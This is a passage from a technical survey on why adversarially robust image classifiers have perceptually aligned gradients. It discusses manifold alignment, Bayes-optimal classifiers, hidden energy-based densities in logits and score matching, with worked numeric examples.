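For example, suppose all natural images lie in a plane in three-dimensional space, where the third coordinate is 0. A linear classifier with gradient $(1, 0, 3)$ has a squared gradient length of 10, and the third coordinate contributes 9 of this, so 90% is off the plane. With gradient $(1, 0, 0.1)$, the share is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each coordinate, the first classifier's output changes by 0.001 on average, measured as a squared change. Removing the noise within the plane reduces this only to 0.0009. For the second classifier, it reduces the average from 0.000101 to 0.000001. If the classifiers have the same bias, they give identical outputs for every image in the plane, so tests on natural images can't distinguish them.

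Squaring the tangent fraction puts the networks that Bordt and colleagues trained on artificial digits on the same scale. The standard network's fraction of 0.31 means that roughly 90% of its squared gradient length was off the manifold, as in the first classifier. Adversarial training moved the gradient much closer to the tangent space, which has only 10 of the 1,024 dimensions, but about 54% of the squared length was still outside it.

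The equality holds for every differentiable classifier whose gradient isn't zero, robust or not, so it can't explain why robust classifiers have aligned gradients. The question becomes why training against perturbations in all directions should reduce sensitivity mainly off the manifold. For larger noise, the equality also depends on how sharply the manifold curves, since a long step off one part of it may land on another.

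### What an ideal classifier would respond to

The tangent space at a photograph of a cat includes changes to the cat and changes to the sofa behind it, so a gradient could lie entirely in this space and still highlight the sofa. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divided each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. A mask $m(x)$ assigns 1 to the signal pixels and 0 to the distractor pixels. They use the mask that assigns 1 to the fewest pixels while leaving a distractor with the same distribution for every class. The signal manifold is the surface on which the signal parts of the images lie.

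They then considered the Bayes-optimal classifier. If all classes are equally common, it assigns class $i$ the probability $p(x \mid i) / \sum_j p(x \mid j)$. The gradient of its log-probability is a difference between scores:

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Srinivas and colleagues argued that each class's score lies along the data manifold, so any weighted sum of the scores does too. They also argued that in the distractor pixels, the score is the same for every class. Since the weights $p(j \mid x)$ add up to one, the weighted average of the scores in those pixels equals each class's score, and the difference between them is zero. The gradient therefore lies on the signal manifold.

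A two-pixel example illustrates the cancellation. The first pixel shows the animal and averages 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The second shows the background and averages 0 for both. Each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. At the image $(0.5, 2)$, the cat score is $(0.5, -2)$ and the dog score is $(-1.5, -2)$. The probability of cat is 0.73, so the weighted average of the scores is about $(-0.04, -2)$. Subtracting this average from the cat score gives the classifier's gradient, about $(0.54, 0)$. The background component is zero in the gradient, although it is the larger component in both scores.

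The cancellation in the proof works only if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class. The definition of a distractor doesn't include this condition, and it is often untrue of photographs. Suppose the lighting varies between photographs and brightens the animal and the background by the same amount $b$. The background pixel is $b$, and the animal pixel is $b$ plus 1 for a cat or minus 1 for a dog, with some noise. The background pixel counts as a distractor because it can't be used on its own to predict the label. But the best classifier subtracts it from the animal pixel to correct for the lighting, so the gradient points along $(1, -1)$ and is as strong on the distractor as on the signal.

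The masks are also a problem. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that for many datasets the whole image is signal. An ordinary MNIST image contains only the digit, and in a dataset that mixes photographs of nature with photographs of deep space, the background helps identify the class. In such cases the theorem shows only that the gradient lies on the data manifold, which doesn't explain why the gradient would leave the background blank. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a definition using subspaces instead of pixels might work better.

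Even with a plain background, cutting a cat out of a photograph leaves a cat-shaped hole that reveals the label. The remainder is uninformative only if the mask also covers enough of the surroundings to hide the outline. The signal is then larger than the object, and a gradient spread over the whole masked area would satisfy the theorem without tracing the cat.

### Why robust training might act mainly off the manifold

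Gradient penalties, Gaussian noise and $L_2$ attacks treat all directions in pixel space alike. Srinivas and colleagues gave two reasons why they might nevertheless have unequal effects. They began with the gradient penalty. The parts of a gradient along and off the manifold are at right angles, so their squared lengths add, and the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2\Big]$$

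The loss $L$ depends only on the outputs at training images, all of which lie on the manifold. Telling the classes apart requires some sensitivity along the manifold, so reducing the loss conflicts with the first penalty but not with the second.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the classifier with gradient $(1, 0, 3)$ has a penalty of 1.0. Setting the third weight to zero reduces the penalty to 0.1 and leaves every output in the plane unchanged. Setting the first weight to zero as well would remove the remaining 0.1, but the classifier could no longer distinguish any images. Adversarial training similarly favors setting the third weight to zero, because an $L_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the classifier's output by $3.16\,\varepsilon$ with the original weights but only by $\varepsilon$ without the third one.

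The argument assumes that training can adjust the two parts separately. In a deep network, the same weights process every change to the image, so reducing sensitivity to one kind of change may affect sensitivity to the other. The loss also constrains the network along the data manifold, whereas the theorem about ideal classifiers concerns the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues noted that their argument is exact only where the two manifolds coincide.

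Their other argument comes from linear models. With weight decay, a linear model's weight vector is a linear combination of the training images. If the images lie in a linear subspace, the weight vector does too, so perturbations orthogonal to the subspace don't change the model's output. They added that weight decay gives zero weight to a pixel that doesn't correlate with the label. The lighting example contradicts this, because a pixel showing only the background is uncorrelated with the label and still improves the prediction.

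Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Melamed and colleagues' theorem about weight decay supplies part of a proof for a network with one hidden layer, because weight decay shrinks the weights orthogonal to the data for the reason given in the first argument. But the theorem applies only to flat data, and to weight decay rather than training against perturbations. The evidence for deep networks and photographs is experimental.

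### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, Gaussian noise, adversarial training and a penalty on changes in output under noise. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it. Slightly varying the code's 128 numbers gave a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They measured how much the output changed under random perturbations within this space and orthogonal to it.

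With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to perturbations off the manifold than to those along it. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was similar across training methods and matches the penalty argument's prediction that reducing sensitivity along the manifold should reduce accuracy.

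These measurements used perturbations of a fixed length, which makes the test easier to pass than the formal definition suggests. Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions has about 96% of its squared length outside a 128-dimensional tangent space. A network can be less sensitive per unit of length off the manifold than on it and still have nearly 96% of its gradient's squared length off the manifold. When the off-manifold curve falls below the on-manifold curve, the gradient is better aligned with the manifold than a random vector is, but it may still point mostly off the manifold.

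The result for standard networks is also hard to reconcile with Bordt and colleagues' finding that standard networks' gradients on CIFAR-10 were better aligned with the manifold than a random vector. If the perturbations were very small, greater sensitivity off the manifold would mean that the gradient was worse aligned than a random vector. The estimates may depend on the autoencoder, which differed between the two groups, and on the size of the perturbations, since finite perturbations don't measure the gradient exactly.

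### Three regimes of robustness

To measure perceptual alignment without asking people, Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with the score. They obtained the score from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's cleaned version of image $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the score of the noisy image distribution is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

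They used LPIPS to measure how closely the classifier's gradient resembles this picture. LPIPS compares two images by the responses they produce inside a standard image network, and it agrees with human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel measures do.

On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training, reached a peak and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues divided the range into three regimes:

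| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high, but falling | roughly constant | high | looks like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | roughly constant | high | most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | drops steeply | less similar to the score |

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity rose and then fell in the same way. On full-sized ImageNet images it rose with robustness, but the networks there were ready-made and none were excessively robust.

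The peak shows that alignment does not always increase with robustness. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust, but its gradient is zero everywhere. Training that pushes a network towards this extreme must eventually remove information about the classes. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues has no such peak, because its gradient keeps turning towards the line joining the class centres while accuracy falls. Srinivas and colleagues concluded that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and that benchmarks should distinguish robustness on the manifold from robustness off it.

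The name "Bayes-aligned" goes beyond the evidence, however. Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues used the score as a substitute for its gradient, on the grounds that both lie on the same data manifold. The two can still look very different. In the two-pixel example, the cat score was $(0.5, -2)$, almost all background, while the ideal classifier's gradient was $(0.54, 0)$. A network whose gradient matched the ideal classifier's exactly would have had low similarity to the score. High similarity might therefore mean that a network's gradient contains the background as well as the object, which is the opposite of what the signal theorem predicts.

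The experiments also differ from the theory in using logits rather than probabilities. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of images in general. The gradients of the ten probabilities always add up to zero, so the theory doesn't apply to the sum of the logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret had also shown that one can change this sum at will without affecting any prediction. The comparison makes more sense if a classifier's logits contain a hidden model of the data, which is a separate explanation. When Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient of the predicted class with the score for that class, the results were qualitatively the same.

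The reference picture also depends on the noise level, and Srinivas and colleagues chose the levels that gave the best-looking scores, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for the smaller ImageNet images. They did so before running the LPIPS comparison, so they didn't tune the choice to favour their hypothesis. But because they chose the reference for its looks, the test partly measures whether gradients look good. This suits the aim of measuring perceptual alignment, but it is weaker evidence that the networks approach the Bayes-optimal classifier.

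### A distracting letter A

Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction between signal and distractor more directly, using images of 56 by 28 pixels that contained an MNIST digit and the letter A, with the A placed at random above or below the digit. The letter was the same in every image and carried no information about the label. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially, then added noise to only the digit or only the letter.

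Both networks reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network, whose gradients were also perceptually aligned. Every image contains the letter A, so it lies on the data manifold, and robustness to changes in natural images as a whole would not account for this result. The result supports the narrower claim that robust networks ignore what carries no information.

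The letter is an unusually easy distractor, though. Only its position varies, and it never overlaps the digit or shares its lighting. Changing the letter also takes the image off the data manifold, because no training image contains a damaged A. The network could have become insensitive to the noise for either reason. A distractor that varied naturally, such as a second digit unrelated to the label, would better separate the two possibilities.

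### Ideal classifiers that are not robust

Srinivas and colleagues connect robust classifiers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, but the Bayes-optimal classifier need not be robust, and in the two-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues it isn't. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the classes form two narrow horizontal ridges, one slightly above the other. The Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient points along $(1, 10)$, so 99% of its squared length is perpendicular to the ridges. If the ridges are the manifold, this gradient points almost entirely off the manifold.

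The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that each class's score lies along the manifold. This assumption holds on the crest of a single ridge. When the classes occupy separate ridges, a point on one crest lies off the other, and the other class's score points across the gap. Which case applies to real images depends on whether one can get from cats to dogs through plausible images or only by leaving the manifold.

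The data don't determine what a Bayes-optimal classifier should do off the manifold. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such a classifier agrees with the true labels wherever there are data, but can still have adversarial examples if the data don't fill the input space. Srinivas and colleagues dealt with this by blurring the data distribution with noise, as a diffusion model does, so that every image has a positive density. Their ideal classifier's behaviour off the manifold therefore comes from the noise they added, and different noise might give a different gradient.

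Adversarial training also does not always aim for the Bayes-optimal classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives a margin condition under which it does: some Bayes-optimal classifier must have a decision boundary that stays away from the data. Without this condition, adversarial training may produce a classifier that differs from every Bayes-optimal one. Photographs probably come close to meeting the condition for small budgets, since people label them accurately with or without small perturbations. But a classifier that also used the faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues could be more accurate than people on ordinary images. The Bayes-optimal classifier would then be vulnerable to small perturbations, and adversarial training would lead away from it.

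### Two measurements from 2026

Two more recent papers examined how closely robust networks follow the directions in which natural images vary, and their results appear to conflict. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% probability. Salvatore and colleagues started from images of pure noise, followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability reached 90%, and analysed how the resulting images varied.

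They used 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including some of the most robust available under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels. They counted dimensions with a ratio that depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. The ratio is 3 for three directions with equal variance, and 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. It was about 10 for natural images of one class, about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks.

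Salvatore and colleagues then took the main directions of variation that cover 90% of the variance in natural images, and the same number from the images grown from noise. They measured the angles between the two sets. The overlap was at chance for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. Including more of the network's directions increased the overlap at about the rate expected by chance, so hardly any of the natural directions were among the robust networks' most important ones.

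Some of the variation in these images comes from the starting noise, which is spread evenly over all directions. A standard network classifies noise confidently after only a slight change, so the resulting images are still almost all noise, and a dimension near 3,072 is unsurprising. The starting noise matters less for the most robust networks, whose images moved a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. Even so, recognisable animals appeared for only a few classes, with dimensions of 80 to 140 in the most robust network illustrated.

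Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured gradients at images that already looked like faces. They studied attacks that reconstruct the people in a face classifier's training set. The attacker takes an image generator trained on other faces and adjusts the generator's input until the classifier recognises the target. The attacker can use only the part of each gradient that lies in the tangent space of the images the generator can produce. Smith and colleagues divided the length of this part by that of the whole loss gradient, as Bordt and colleagues had done with their autoencoder.

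They tested two network designs on two collections of celebrity photographs. Squaring their average ratios gives the approximate share of the gradient's squared length that the generator could express:

| Training | Ratio of lengths | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.39 to 0.51 | 15 to 26% |
| Standard | 0.14 to 0.22 | 2 to 5% |
| Anti-adversarial | 0.02 to 0.03 | under 0.1% |

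Anti-adversarial training deliberately makes a network fragile while keeping it accurate. On one dataset, a ResNet-152 trained this way classified 94.1% of unperturbed images correctly, and the standard network classified 94.3% correctly. Under perturbations of only 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fragile network's accuracy was 11.9% and the standard network's was 93.9%. The expressible share was lower in the fragile network by a factor of almost 50, although the two networks were nearly equally accurate on unperturbed images. This is good evidence that changing a network's robustness can change how closely its gradient follows plausible images.

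The relationship is not simple, however. Adversarial training with a larger budget raised the ratio on one collection and lowered it on the other, where both budgets were higher. This would fit a peak at intermediate robustness, but two budgets per collection are too few to establish one. A network trained to be overconfident was hardly more robust than the standard network, yet it had a ratio of 0.22 and its gradients visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth. About 95% of its squared gradient length lay off the manifold as this generator represents it, so visible structure evidently doesn't require most of the gradient to lie on that manifold.

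Both papers mainly used networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, so the type of attack doesn't explain why their results differ. Smith and colleagues measured gradients close to plausible faces and compared them with the directions available at each image. Salvatore and colleagues began far from any photograph and compared the accumulated results with one fixed set of directions for a whole class. A curved manifold can have a different tangent space at every point, so gradients might align with the tangent space at each point without matching the fixed set.

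The theory of Srinivas and colleagues concerns small changes to natural images, and the evidence from faces partly supports it there. It makes no prediction about gradients at images of pure noise, so it is better suited to explaining how a gradient outlines an object already in an image than how following gradients can produce one. Santurkar and colleagues generated images from blurred seeds that already varied in the directions typical of natural images, so their classifier may not have had to perform the task that most of Salvatore and colleagues' networks failed.

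## The view that a classifier's gradients come from a hidden model of the data

A robust classifier's gradient might look like an object because the network has learned which images of each class are probable, as well as how to label them. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) showed how to derive a probability density over images from any classifier's logits. The gradient of a class's logit is then a score, which points towards more probable images of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that gradients look structured when this hidden density resembles that of the real data.

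### From logits to a density

An energy-based model gives every image $x$ a number $E(x)$, its energy, and defines the density

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. Images with low energy have high density. Computing $Z$ is infeasible, but the score, $-\nabla_x E(x)$, does not involve it.

Grathwohl and colleagues treated each logit as the negative energy of an image paired with a label:

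$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}{Z}$$

Summing the first formula over all classes gives the second, in which the energy of an image is $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$, the negative "log-sum-exp" of the logits. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

The density within one class is the joint density divided by the overall probability of that class, which is another constant. The two scores of the hidden model are therefore

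$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x z_i(x), \qquad \nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\, \nabla_x z_j(x)$$

The first is the logit gradient. The second is a weighted average of logit gradients, and subtracting it from a logit gradient gives the log-probability gradient. Srinivas and colleagues compared a diffusion model with the plain sum of logit gradients, which lacks these weights and so isn't exactly the hidden model's score.

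Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that, on this view, when Simonyan and colleagues maximised a logit to find an image typical of a class, they were searching for the most probable image of that class under the hidden density. But these formulas hold for every classifier, including an untrained one, so they can't show that the hidden density resembles that of real images.

### Two classifiers with the same probabilities

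A one-dimensional example shows how wrong the hidden density can be. Suppose an image is a single number $x$. Cats follow a normal distribution with mean 1, dogs follow one with mean $-1$, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The logits

$$z_{\text{cat}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$$

are the true log-densities up to a constant, so the hidden model is correct. Adding $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+1)$ to both gives the much simpler logits $x$ and $-x$. In both cases the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $2x$, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities everywhere. At $x = 3$ they compare as follows:

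| At $x = 3$ | True log-densities | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | −2 | 3 |
| Dog logit | −8 | −3 |
| Probability of cat | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the cat log-probability | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The first classifier's logit gradient points back towards 1, where cats are most common, while the second's points away from it. If $x$ could range from $-5$ to 5, the most probable cat under the second hidden density would be 5, a value that real cats almost never take. Adding a suitable multiple of $x$ to both logits would give the logit gradient any other value, but the log-probability gradient would still be 0.005.

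Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both classifiers no matter how much labelled data there is. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that an individual logit gradient may reveal nothing about how a classifier makes its decisions. Adversarial training leaves the same freedom because it applies the cross-entropy to perturbed images.

Training does settle the choice in many networks, but it does not select the true density. For each image, cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total. If the last layer is linear, as in most image networks, plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy therefore leaves the sum of that layer's class weight vectors at its random starting value, and weight decay shrinks the sum towards zero. The logits of every image then add up to nearly the same constant. In the example, this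 condition selects $x$ and $-x$, the pair with the wrong hidden density. The argument does not cover optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. Logit gradients in such a network depend on its probabilities, but the labels do not make its hidden density match the data.

A different set of labels could. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds an extra class consisting of noise. If the noise is spread evenly over the input space, an ideal classifier satisfies

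$$z_i(x) - z_{\text{noise}}(x) = \log p(x \mid y=i) + \text{constant}$$

In the one-dimensional example, the gradient of this difference for cats is $-2$ at $x = 3$, whatever function one adds to all the logits. A classifier needs only the ratio of the two densities to tell cats from dogs, but it has to learn where cats are common to tell them from noise. The method is harder to apply to photographs, because they are so easy to tell from static that a classifier can succeed without learning their density in detail. Grathwohl and colleagues noted that related methods are difficult to extend to high-dimensional data.

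### Training the hidden density

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the density directly by maximising $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, and called the result a joint energy-based model. The first term is the ordinary classification objective. To increase the second, each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that have high probability under the current model. They found such images by taking 20 steps along the gradient of the log-sum-exp, adding a little random noise at each step.

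On CIFAR-10, the joint model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. Its generated images had an FID of 38.4, compared with 25.3 for the better of two purely generative models. The joint model was considerably more robust than a standard network, even without training on adversarial examples, but at many perturbation budgets it was less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

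They also started from noise and followed each network's gradients until it classified the image as a car with over 90% confidence. The standard network's image was still unstructured noise at that point, while an adversarially trained network's had some unrealistic structure. The joint model's image contained recognisable parts of cars. Learning the density of images can therefore produce both robustness and gradients that form object features when followed. These results do not show that a network trained for robustness has learned the density.

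The training was unstable, and runs often diverged and had to be restarted. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) says later work made it more stable and reduced the compute it needs, but notes that almost all of these models have been for images. Other researchers have been cautious about the hidden density of an ordinary classifier. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) describes a speech generator that uses gradients of this kind from a fixed classifier only as inputs to a second network, which learns the actual score.

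### Matching the hidden score to the data

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why logit gradients have any structure, given that they could be anything. To test whether a better hidden density gives clearer gradients, they needed a way to improve the density without computing $Z$. They used score matching, a method published by Aapo Hyvärinen in 2005, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the true one. For class $i$, this is

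$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}\|^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{trace}(\nabla_x^2 z_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x z_i\|^2\right] + \text{constant}$$

where the averages are over real images of the class. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it and leaves the trace, which is the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each pixel. The trace is negative where the logit curves downwards in most directions, as it does at a peak. The right-hand side is therefore low when real images lie near peaks of the logit and not on steep slopes.

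For cats in the one-dimensional example, the true log-density has a second derivative of $-1$ and an average squared slope of 1, so the objective is $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. The logit $x$ has a second derivative of 0 and a slope of 1, so the objective is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$. Score matching can therefore distinguish the two classifiers even though their probabilities are identical.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 second derivatives to add up, which is too expensive to do exactly at every training step. A standard estimate uses random directions but still needs two backward passes through the network. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced it with

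$$\operatorname{trace}(\nabla_x^2 z_i) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[z_i(x+v) - z_i(x)\right]$$

For small noise $v$, the effect of the logit's slope averages to zero, so the average change in the logit comes from its curvature. Estimating the trace this way takes only one extra forward pass through the network. The trace term then means that adding noise to a real image should lower its logit.

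Writing $h(x)$ for this estimate, they trained with the loss

$$L + \lambda\left(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x z_i\|^2 + \mu\, h(x)^2\right)$$

The last term stops the density from collapsing into an infinitely sharp spike at each training image. They also replaced the ReLU units with a smooth version, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

### What happened when the match changed

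Srinivas and Fleuret trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had standard training, the second used score matching, and the third had only a penalty on the logit gradient. For the fourth, they did the opposite of score matching by increasing the trace, up to a limit, to make the hidden density worse.

They then generated images from random inputs by raising a class's logit, and counted how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class:

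| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the images were realistic, but those from the score-matched and penalised networks were smoother. These networks also had more recognisable gradient maps than the standard network, and the anti-score-matched network had the noisiest maps. The standard network's hidden density was badly wrong in that it was higher for noisy images than for real ones. Score matching and the gradient penalty both reduced this problem.

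To test the maps as explanations, the researchers replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy fell. They didn't use another common measure, the change in a logit, because that change is a ratio of hidden densities. The score-matched and penalised networks did best. Their gradients were better than the standard network's own gradients at finding pixels that the standard network didn't need, which supports the idea that these gradients mark where the object is. But a map taken from one network can't directly describe another network's computation, so a map can do well on this test without showing what a particular classifier uses.

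These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't separate the effect of a better density from that of a smoother network. Score matching includes a gradient penalty, and the penalty alone gave better images. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and left it unexplained. The one-dimensional example suggests a partial reason. A flat logit scores 0 on the score-matching objective, worse than the true log-density at $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ but better than the logit $x$ at $+\tfrac{1}{2}$. So a penalty on slopes can improve a bad hidden density by removing false slopes, but it can't supply the right ones on its own.

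Results also varied across settings. In 7 of 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the independent classifier recognised images from the score-matched network less often than those from the standard network, and in two of these the score-matched network's own accuracy fell below 35%. The best combination reached 85.6% recognition and 75.4% test accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching would have effects similar to adversarial training, but they did not test any of the networks against adversarial attacks and left the conjecture for others to check.

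### The connection through noise

Noise provides a more exact connection between scores and robust training. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a clean image $x$ and gets $\tilde{x}$. The log-density of that step has the gradient $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$ with respect to $\tilde{x}$. Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced $\tilde{x}$ gives the formula that Srinivas and colleagues used to get a score from a diffusion model:

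$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \frac{D(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $D(\tilde{x})$ is the average of those clean images, which is the best reconstruction by squared error. If adding noise of variance 1 to a cat from the example gives 3, the best reconstruction is 2, halfway between 3 and the average cat, so the score is $-1$.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used Bayes' rule to write the gradient of a class's log-probability as its class-conditional score minus the score of images in general. Substituting the denoising formula for both scores gives

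$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{D_y(\tilde{x}) - D(\tilde{x})}{\sigma^2}$$

where $D_y$ is the best reconstruction by someone who knows that the class is $y$. The noisy image has cancelled out. If a noisy picture could show a cat or a dog, the general reconstruction blends the two, and the reconstruction for a cat might have pointed ears. The ideal classifier's gradient for cat is the difference between these reconstructions, so it would show the ears in the place where this particular picture could have them.

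This would explain how one gradient can both trace an object and add features of a class. It may also explain why more noise gave Kaur and colleagues more coherent images. When the noise is weak, the reconstruction is nearly certain and knowing the class changes only small details, but when the noise is strong, knowing the class can change the whole layout. For a similar reason, Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level for their gradients. At low noise the two scores were almost identical and their difference had no visible meaning, while at high noise the gradient had little to do with the image.

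The formula is exact for an ideal classifier of noisy images. A network trained on noisy images approximates that classifier only to the extent that its probabilities are accurate. Kaur and colleagues also followed the gradients of averaged logits, not of log-probabilities. The formula does not apply to PGD training, which adds no Gaussian noise.

The link between gradient penalties and score matching is looser. Srinivas and colleagues note that training with weak noise is equivalent to a gradient penalty in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. Score matching contains such a penalty, but it also contains the trace term, and without that term the best density is flat. Smoothing and gradient penalties therefore resemble one part of score matching, and no one has derived the whole objective from them. The penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez can't correct the part of the hidden density that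 all classes share, because it applies to the loss gradient, which doesn't depend on that part.

### Changing the generative share

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) compared the joint models directly with human perception. They trained versions that differed in the weight $\alpha$ given to modelling the images, from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only) in steps of 0.1. Within each benchmark, they kept the architecture and data the same. They rescaled the density term at each training step so that both objectives had comparable effects on the network's weights.

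An intermediate value was best on all six tests of agreement with people. The best value was about 0.8 for matching how people divide their answers on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and 0.5 to 0.6 for most other tests, which included judgements of glossiness and of similarity between image patches. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best joint models chose the shape about 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

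The test closest to perceptually aligned gradients used the ClickMe dataset, in which people had marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that helped them recognise the object. The models' maps agreed most with these marks at $\alpha = 0.3$, where they were concentrated on the object. They were diffuse and fragmented at 0 and less selective at higher values. This peak suggests that useful maps need information about the labels as well as the images, because agreement would be expected to keep rising with the generative share if only a better density mattered. A density model also has to account for the background, while people marked the parts that identify the object.

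Chang Ortega and colleagues compressed the images with an autoencoder to reduce the computation needed to train on ImageNet. Their maps are therefore not ordinary input gradients, but gradients projected back to pixels by the autoencoder's decoder. The decoder had learned to produce images and may have contributed some of the visible structure, although it was the same for every $\alpha$. The model at $\alpha = 1$ had never trained on labels, so its poor results are unsurprising on tests that required class predictions. The improvement over $\alpha = 0$ is more informative. The paper reported no adversarial attacks, so the experiment does not show whether the models that agreed best with people were also the most robust.

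### The objection from loss gradients

The hidden density was meant to explain why logit gradients have structure even though the labels don't determine them. But the gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted for adversarially trained networks were loss gradients, which don't change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features* (2021), which tests whether logit gradients mark the pixels that matter for the label, also reports that its results hold for loss gradients. So the alignment of robust gradients can't depend only on the part of the logits that the labels don't determine.

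Srinivas and Fleuret also made a separate argument about loss gradients. Adding a rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10. Networks with almost the same losses can therefore have very different loss gradients. Unlike a logit shift, the ripple changes the loss slightly, and a gradient penalty or averaging over noise would suppress it.

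Kaur and colleagues got more convincing images by raising a logit than by reducing the cross-entropy, which favours the density view. If the logits contain a good hidden density, raising a logit should make an image more natural as well as more typical of its class. Reducing the cross-entropy instead follows the gradient of the class's log-probability, which leaves out the score of images in general. But the loss gradient shrinks towards zero once the network is confident, which could produce the same result without any hidden density.

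Loss gradients depend on the class densities only through their ratios. The logits $x$ and $-x$ are a poor model of cats and dogs but give exactly the right log-probability gradient. Likewise, a robust network whose class probabilities were close to an ideal classifier's could have well-aligned loss gradients without any useful model of which images are probable.

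## The view that adversarial training fits an energy-based model

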